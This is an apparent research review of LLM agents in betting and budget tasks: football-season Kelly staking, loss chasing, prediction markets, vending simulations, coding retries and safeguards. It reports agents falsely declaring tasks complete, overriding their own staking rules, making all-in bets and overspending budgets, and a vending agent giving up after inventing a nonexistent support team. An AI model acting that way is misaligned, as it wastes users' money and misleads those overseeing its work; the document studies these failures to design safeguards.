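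A human with two years' experience of football modelling spent a week on the same task, scored 73.1% on the rubric and made a 5.1% profit from 39 bets. This is weak evidence that the odds can be beaten, because the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by the bettor's estimates. When Grady and colleagues gave Opus the rubric, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs was 0.7%. Giving it a library of research papers didn't help.

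### Planned stakes and actual stakes

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent used neither the Kelly rule nor any other principled way of setting stakes. In seven runs, the agent wrote code to calculate the Kelly stake but never called it.

Kimi K2.5 is the most extreme case. In one run it wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, a common precaution against overestimating one's edge. But it never managed to run its prediction script because it sent about fifty malformed commands in a row. One malformed call then bet £251, 98% of its balance, on a match between Burnley and Luton.

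Grady and colleagues don't give the odds for that bet, but a comparable match shows how far it was from any sensible stake. Suppose the odds on a team are 2.10, meaning that a winning £1 bet returns £2.10 including the stake, and the agent estimates a 50% chance of winning. The net odds are 1.10, so the Kelly stake is

(1.10 × 0.50 − 0.50)/1.10 = 0.045,

or 4.5% of the balance. Kimi had about £256, so the full Kelly stake would have been £11.60 and its own function would have staked £2.90. The actual bet was about 86 times as large. At these odds, the Kelly rule prescribes a 98% stake only for a bet with a 99% chance of winning.

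The Kelly formula gives a sound stake only if the probability used in it is accurate. In one Opus run, the first match of the season was Burnley, newly promoted, against Manchester City, the champions. Opus's forecasting model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance at odds of 8.0, which imply 12.5%. The Kelly stake for those numbers is 31.5% of the balance, and Opus bet a quarter of that, £17. It bet another £11 on a draw and on a low-scoring game, and lost all £28. Opus followed its staking plan exactly, but with the market's estimate, the Kelly stake on Burnley would have been zero.

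Over the season, all five models estimated probabilities less accurately than the market. Grady and colleagues measured this using log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better. The gap between the model's log loss and the market's was 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Opus, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi. Models with smaller gaps had higher average returns.

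These gaps can be used to calculate how much money the agents would have kept if they had followed the Kelly rule perfectly. Let p be the agent's probability and q the probability implied by the odds. A full Kelly bet multiplies the balance by p/q if it wins and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it loses. The logarithm of the balance therefore changes, on average, by the market's log loss minus the agent's. For Opus, it would have fallen by an average of 0.016 per bet, or 3.2 over 202 bets, leaving e^(−3.2), or about 4%, of its money. Kimi would have kept less than a millionth.

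This rough estimate treats the bets as if they came one at a time. Still, it means execution failure can't fully explain the losses. Kimi's unused function would have prevented the sudden £251 bet, but with forecasts that poor, even small stakes would have lost money steadily.

GPT-5.4's runs also show that an agent can survive without using the Kelly formula. It wrote about the formula at length, but staked 4% to 8% of its balance instead and never went bankrupt. Small stakes that shrink with the balance seem to matter more than the exact formula. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) supports treating staking as a skill separate from forecasting. On past prediction-market data, explicit rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk improved the results of an unchanged forecaster, though the sample was modest and the result is preliminary.

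### Were the ruined agents chasing losses?

Grady and colleagues describe what happened in each of the six bankrupt runs, though not bet by bet.

| Model | What the agent did | Is it loss chasing? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Placed thirteen bets on the second matchday, together worth 38% of its balance | Unlikely, with only one matchday behind it |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Began to accept bets with an expected loss of up to 10% | Possible, but the timing is unclear |
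| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Staked £10 on every bet | No escalation |
| GLM-5 | Staked a quarter of the Kelly amount and lasted until matchday 76 | No sign of it |
| Kimi K2.5 | Bet 98% of its balance through a malformed command | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Removed its minimum winning probability early, then overrode its Kelly calculation and bet everything | Possible, but its motive is unclear |

Kimi's accidental bet can't have been an attempt to win money back, because its balance of £256 was above the £220 it started with. Its other bankruptcy looks more like escalation. The all-in final bet doesn't show this by itself, because any agent that goes bankrupt ends up staking everything it has left. The override is more suspicious, though much depends on whether Kimi had £5 or £150 at the time.

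The constant £10 stakes would still score positive on the 2026 loss-chasing measure from the slot-machine study, because the balance was shrinking. In Gemini's profitable run, the stakes didn't shrink after losses either, because the code calculated each stake from a fixed balance of £200.

GLM-5's bankruptcy is puzzling, because a bettor who stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount on one match at a time can't lose everything. The agent may have placed several bets at once that together used up the balance, applied a minimum stake, or not followed its rule.

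Agents running the two strongest models sometimes did the opposite of chasing losses. One Opus agent cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after repeated losses. Another rebuilt its forecasting model after losing £28 on the first day, and later recovered from £135 to £219. A GPT-5.4 agent concluded that it couldn't beat the market and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays, which was as close as the rules allowed to not betting.

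GPT-5.4's best run is a harder test because the agent lost ten bets in a row after its balance reached £496. It recovered with a later bet of £8.64 at odds of 10.0, which returned £86.40. If the agent was still staking 8% of its balance, as its rule required, it had £108 left when it placed that bet. Under the same rule, it would have staked about £40 at its peak. The agent kept betting through a large loss, but its stakes appear to have fallen with its balance.

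GLM-5 provided the clearest possible example of chasing losses by betting at longer odds. In one run, its balance rose to £464 through winning bets on unlikely results, then fell to £155 in the final fifteen matchdays while it was, in Grady and colleagues' words, "chasing underdogs". It may have been trying to get back to its peak. But bets on underdogs had made the money, so it could equally have been repeating what had worked, which is closer to win chasing. In its best run, GLM-5 responded to a fall to £93 by becoming more selective about its bets.

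Some agents stopped betting for reasons unrelated to caution. In eight of the 25 runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended. One Kimi agent did so 39 times as its balance fell from £220 to £40. Counting these halts as decisions to walk away after losses would misclassify confused agents as prudent.

Large losses don't require chasing. An agent with no edge that stakes 5% of its balance on each bet loses about 0.25% of its balance per bet on average. At that rate, it would lose 43% over 221 bets, the average number GLM-5 placed. GLM-5 lost 52% on average, though its staking rules varied between runs.

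### When it makes sense to keep betting

A slot machine player who knows the odds should stop regardless of past results. A football bettor, however, may have a real edge, and under the Kelly rule should then keep betting after a loss. Continuing to bet is therefore not an error in itself, and the agent has to judge whether its losses show that it never had an edge.

A season of bets is too short to show reliably whether a bettor has an edge. At odds of 2.10, a bettor with a 50% chance of winning gains 5% per bet on average. If the market odds are accurate after removing the bookmaker's margin, the true chance is about 45% and the bettor loses 5%. After 115 equal bets, GPT-5.4's average for a season, the bettor with an edge is behind about 30% of the time, and the bettor without one is ahead about as often. An agent that has lost money by midseason could therefore reasonably think it has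 been unlucky.

An agent can judge whether it has an edge better by comparing its forecasts with the market's than by looking at its profits, because the comparison can use every match, including those it didn't bet on. The GPT-5.4 agent that switched to penny stakes made this comparison and found that its log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971, so it had no reason to expect to overcome the bookmakers' margin. An agent that finds no edge this way and still raises its stakes is making a mistake that a bettor with good forecasts and bad luck is not making.

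Grady and colleagues found that runs in which the agent kept adapting its approach lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs with no adaptation. The difference may partly reflect which models adapted, since the GPT-5.4 agents adapted most. Adaptation also isn't always an improvement. When a script sets its stakes, an agent could chase losses by lowering its standard for an acceptable bet, which is also an adaptation.

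### What the betting logs would need to show

To detect chasing in these runs, researchers would first need the balance before each matchday and the total staked on it, because matches on the same day can settle together. They would also need the odds and the agent's estimated probability for every bet. From these they could calculate the stake that the agent's own rule prescribed, and then compare

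ln(actual stake / prescribed stake)

after losing matchdays and after winning ones. An agent that follows its rule scores zero in both cases, even if its pound stakes rise because it has found a better bet. An agent that overrides the rule to recover money would score higher after losses. Penny bets would need separate treatment, because a deliberate retreat to pennies would otherwise dominate the average.

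That comparison would miss an agent that chases by changing its staking rule or by becoming too optimistic. Researchers would also have to record each change to the staking code, with the balance at the time, and check whether the agent's probabilities rise further above the market's after losses. A shift towards long odds late in a losing season would be a third sign.

The test suggested for the slot machine, which compares agents with equal balances but different histories, would also work here. Two agents with the same forecasting code would each have £150 at matchday 60, but one would have started with £220 and the other with £100.

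### Prediction markets and newer models

Prediction markets trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a real exchange, for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On Polymarket, another exchange, the average loss over four weeks was 1.1%, though one of the six made no trades there.

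Trading frequency alone doesn't explain the Kalshi losses. Grok 4.1 Fast lost the most with only 129 trades, while Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 and lost 25.9%. A different Grok model was 15.5% ahead in early February and finished 20.0% down. Larger bets after losses could cause such a fall, but so could a run of bad forecasts at unchanged stakes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues limited how far an agent could escalate its bets by capping its position in any one market at 15% of its account, partly so that models could keep trading after losses. An agent could still spread nearly all its money over seven markets. The prompt also included a summary of recent losing patterns to avoid, so caution after a loss might come from that advice rather than from the model. The researchers recorded the size and result of every trade and the agents' reasoning, which is most of the data needed to test for chasing.

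*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) is a simulator that replays past Kalshi markets, including the fees. Every agent sees the same sequence of prices, so the simulator would suit that test too. The only language model in the baseline results is GPT-4.1-nano, which is too small to represent the strongest models.

The newest models in any of these benchmarks bet on the 2026 football World Cup. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches before they were played, so the models could not have learned the results in training. Each model placed a virtual $100 bet on every match and reflected on the final score afterwards. Because the bets were fixed, a model could not raise its stake or quit after losing. It could chase losses only by picking less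 likely results, so a test for chasing would have to compare the odds each model chose after wins and after losses.

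## What does this predict for agents that manage a budget?

The gambling experiments suggest that an agent is most likely to waste its budget when it can choose a new stake after each loss, hasn't reached its target, faces no consequences if the money runs out, and hasn't been told that the activity loses money on average.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Being free to change the stake had a very large effect on LLaMA, but the test that isolated this effect covered only that model. In the investment game, the goal prompt made bankruptcy clearly more common in the four commercial models but barely more common in the two open-weight ones. Explicitly telling the models that playing the slot machine loses money, and advising them to stop, almost eliminated Gemini's bankruptcies but not LLaMA's.

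The condition about the consequences of ruin is mostly an inference, because the gambling experiments never varied what the remaining money was worth. The closest test is the business task that Barkett and colleagues gave to o4-mini. The model gave a failing division slightly less money when it had chosen that division itself than when a predecessor had. In the first case, the prompt also warned that the model's job depended on sound judgment. The warning may have made the model more careful, but its effect can't be separated from the effect of being responsible for the first choice.

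If the slot machine results carry over to agents that manage a budget, the typical failure will be a long run of moderate bets, as in LLaMA's games. An agent can therefore use up its budget without placing any single bet that looks alarming.

The bankruptcy rates are not forecasts for real budgets, because the money was imaginary, the games were short and the models were small or old. More importantly, stopping was always the right choice in Lee and colleagues' two games, whereas a trader or a shop often has good reason to continue after a loss. The table applies the four conditions to three kinds of budget.

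| Budget | New stake after each loss | Unmet target | Who bears the cost of ruin | Does the agent know that it loses money on average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading capital | Usually | If the user asks for a certain return | The user | Often nobody knows in advance |
| Advertising or purchasing | Yes, but results arrive late | Usually, such as a number of sales | The user | Only if it knows what a sale is worth |
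| Repeated attempts at a task | Yes, unless a program limits them | Yes, until the task is done | The user | It has to judge from its failures |

### Trading capital

Suppose a user gives an agent $10,000 and asks for $11,000 by the end of the month. After some bad trades, the account holds $9,000, so the agent now needs a gain of 22% instead of 10%. The target gives it a reason to take more risk, as in bold play. An agent that aims for steady growth doesn't have this reason.

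If an agent chases losses, its records would show larger positions, more borrowing or more volatile assets after losing trades than after winning ones at the same account value. Poor planning would produce oversized positions after both. The user could also remove the target halfway through. If the positions shrank, the target was probably causing the large positions, rather than the losses.

The strongest football agents fit the prediction. Their task was to grow their money over a season, with no fixed sum to reach, and some of them cut their stakes after losing. This is weak evidence because no agent played the same season with a target.

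### An advertising or purchasing budget

None of the studies discussed here gave an agent an advertising budget, so they don't directly test the prediction for this case. Suppose an agent has $3,000 to win 1,000 subscribers in 30 days. After 15 days it has spent $1,500 and won 300 subscribers, at $5 each. At that price, the remaining $1,500 will buy only 300 more, so the agent will miss the target however fast it spends.

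An agent that now triples its daily spending to catch up is escalating. Whether it should spend anything more depends on how much a subscriber is worth. It should stop if each subscriber is worth $4, but continue despite the disappointing start if each is worth $8. A subscriber's value therefore plays the same role as the slot machine's odds, and a prompt that gives only the target omits that value.

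Chasing is harder to detect when results arrive late, because an agent may place its next order before it learns how the last one sold. *AutoVend* (2026) describes two simulations of online selling with such delays. In MerchantBench, feedback arrives at different speeds, and in E-Commerce Bench, the shops receive their money late. To test for chasing, researchers would have to date each loss from when it appeared in the agent's prompt.

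So far, simulated businesses provide clearer examples of poor planning than of loss chasing. In *AutoVend*, agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that controlled stock by fixed rules. They may have chased losses by ordering too much after bad sales, but ordering too little or too late could also explain the result.

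In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine. During its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. It later sent an email about "Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". Giving up over a stocking problem is closer to the opposite of loss chasing.

Agents can also overspend without any earlier loss. In one *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) test, three models answered 72 questions that needed only cheap evidence, with budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units. Gemini's average spending rose from 116 to 191 to 248 units as the budget grew. It bought an expensive research service in 1.4% of tasks under the two smaller budgets and in 19.4% under the largest. With the 90-unit budget, Gemini and Claude Sonnet both spent more than 90 units on average, so that budget can't have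 been a hard limit.

### Repeated attempts at a failing task

A coding agent that keeps trying to fix a bug spends tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Each new attempt is like a bet, with the cost of the attempt as the stake. Unlike spins of a slot machine, failed attempts are evidence of how likely the agent is to succeed.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent is able to fix a bug, and each attempt at a bug it can fix succeeds half the time. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 25% at first, 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 6% after three. If an attempt costs $1 and a fix is worth $12, the agent should stop after three failures. A loss chaser becomes more willing to pay for another attempt as failures accumulate, when a sensible agent would become less willing.

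Failed runs use more resources than successful ones. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), unresolved coding tasks used about 698,000 tokens on average, compared with about 259,000 for resolved ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports medians of about 182,000 input tokens for failed runs and 82,000 for completed ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones, depending on the coding agent.

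These figures are poor evidence of loss chasing because an agent that never reacts to failure would produce them too. For example, if each attempt succeeds half the time and the agent stops after a success or after ten attempts, successful runs take about two attempts on average and failed runs take ten. Hard tasks also cause failure and extra work, as *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) points out. But difficulty can't explain all the variation, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's most expensive run on a problem typically cost twice as much as its cheapest run on the same problem.

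The cost of each attempt can also rise even when the agent hasn't decided to spend more. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* explains that the program sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step, so later steps use more tokens. Similarly, in the slot machine task, an unchanged stake becomes a larger share of a shrinking balance. Switching to a more expensive model or running more parallel attempts after a failure would be a better sign of escalation than a rising cost per attempt.

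*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on persistence. In its experiment, seven agents answered questions with a broken search tool that returned irrelevant text. The models asked to rate the results judged 97–100% of them useless, yet most agents kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, but stopped to answer only one of those questions. When the program forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

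But failure itself did little to keep the agents searching. In the three smallest models, each further useless result lowered the chance of stopping by only one or two percentage points. When told the maximum number of steps, these models waited until the last one to answer. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, the models roughly doubled their searches with the broken tool and did no better. Such an agent will waste more when its budget is larger because it fails to stop, not because it is trying to recover its losses.

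*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports a clearer effect of past failures. Xiao and Yu gave nine models either a record of ten searches that led nowhere or an equally long record of searches unrelated to the answer. Eight models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the first record than after the second. The difference was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven. It was 15 points for Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, so the effect isn't limited to old or small models.

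This is the closest result to escalation of commitment, but it has another explanation. The prompt told the agent to continue from where it had left off, and only the dead-end record contained a trail to continue. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than someone else's also made no detectable difference, though an agent trying to justify its own past effort should have behaved differently in the two cases.

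Past spending may not affect an agent's choices when the prompt makes clear that the prospects are poor. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B chose whether to continue a project after reading that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. Mentioning the money already spent had no effect on the model's choices, whereas it shifts people's choices by about 35 points. This fits the prediction that agents are safer when they know they are in a losing activity, though the model answered only a single question, which is much easier than a long task.

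### Comparing the safeguards

The strongest evidence favours safeguards that a program enforces.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The program sets the stake | LLaMA went bankrupt in 0% to 15% of slot-machine games, depending on the stake | A large stake can still ruin an agent that keeps playing |
| The agent commits to one stake | LLaMA went bankrupt in 5% of games, against 85% when it could revise the stake | The agent can't reduce the stake after losing |
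| A lower limit on each bet | Fixed-stake bankruptcy in the investment game was 5.8% at $10 and 46.5% at $70 | It does not limit total spending |
| A forced stop | Search agents answered more questions correctly | It can end a sound investment |
| Monitoring | Showing small models their count of useless results did not make them stop on it | Someone or something has to act on the warning |

The first two results partly reflect games that LLaMA declined to play or left early, so they are evidence about when the model stops as well as how much it stakes. A commitment also has to be one the agent can't bypass. In the football season, several agents wrote code for careful staking and then never used it. A program that stakes a small, fixed share of the current balance would take the choice away from the agent and still reduce the stake after a loss.

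A lower limit on each bet may only delay ruin. The investment game of Lee and colleagues lasted up to 100 rounds. An agent that staked $10 in every round would stake $1,000 in total and, if its money lasted, lose $100 on average, its entire starting balance. The agent therefore also needs a limit on total spending.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) hypothesizes that telling a coding agent about an enforced token budget reduces waste. The search experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since agents that knew their limit tended to use all of it. In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues told agents to answer after five useless results in a row, but only two of the four open models followed the rule even partly. Having the program enforce the same rule raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points in those four models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

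None of these studies tested a forced stop after a set loss of money, so its benefit for gambling or trading agents is an inference from the search experiment. It would at least cap the loss, as long as the agent can't lose more than the remaining allowance in one bet.

Monitoring should cover the number of bets and the total spent, because a monitor that flags only large stakes would miss LLaMA's long runs of moderate ones.

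### Training the behaviour out of a model

Instead of restricting an agent, a developer could try to train it not to chase losses. *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Du, 2025) proposes a method that penalises wrong answers more heavily during training, teaches the model to estimate probabilities and makes it more cautious after errors. But the paper uses "loss chasing" to mean giving a riskier answer to a question after a mistake, with risk scored by factual error, controversy and uncertainty. Even if the method fully succeeded, that would not show that the model bets less after losing money.

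The part meant to prevent chasing is also flawed, because it can let a model that makes more mistakes take more risk. It lowers the model's risk tolerance according to a "recent error rate", which the formula defines as recent errors divided by all recorded errors. A model whose only error is recent has a rate of 1, while a model with 100 errors, ten of them recent, has a rate of 0.1.

The reported results are too unreliable to use. The abstract gives a 24.3% reduction in loss chasing, but the results section gives 52.4%. The larger figure matches the table, where the rate is 0.187 for GPT-4 and 0.089 for the trained 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller figure may have been miscopied from the untrained LLaMA 2-70B's rate of 0.243. Du also names the anti-chasing part as one of the two most effective, but in the table that adds the parts one by one, the penalty for wrong answers lowers the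 overall gambling score most.

The paper gives no sample sizes, margins of error, training data or code, so nobody can repeat the training or check whether the differences are real. It has a single author and no independent replication. The paper is best treated as a proposal without usable evidence. A proper test would be to train one copy of a model this way, leave another unchanged and have both play the same betting games.

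### Giving up too soon

Safeguards against loss chasing can make the opposite error more common: abandoning a sound investment after bad luck. Coding agents already make both errors. *LoLBench* (2026) lists both retrying a failed action unchanged and not retrying a failed tool action among its failure modes. GPT-5.4 sometimes spent too little from the start. In the *EcoAgent-Bench* tasks that required expensive research, it bought that research in only 3 of 115 cases under the largest budget, which was twice the cost of the research route.

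A stopping rule has to balance the two errors. In *BAGEN* (2026), a program ended each run as soon as the model predicted failure. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failing runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens and also had the highest rate of wrongly abandoned runs, 6.6%. The rule in the search experiment can similarly stop too early, just before a broken source recovers.

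For a bettor with a real edge, the cost of a forced stop depends heavily on the size of the stakes. Take the earlier bettor who wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes the Kelly share, 10% of the balance. Suppose a program stops this bettor for good once the balance falls from $100 to $50 or less. If B is the current balance, the average value of 1/B after the next bet is

0.55/(1.1B) + 0.45/(0.9B) = 1/B.

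The average of 1/B therefore stays at 1/100. If the bettor never reaches the stop, the balance grows without limit and 1/B approaches zero, so in the long run only the cases that reach the stop contribute to the average. The balance in those cases is between $45 and $50, so the chance of reaching the stop is between 45% and 50%. The rule would eventually remove almost half of all bettors who made no mistakes. With stakes of 2.5% of the balance, a quarter of the Kelly share, it would remove fewer than one in a hundred.
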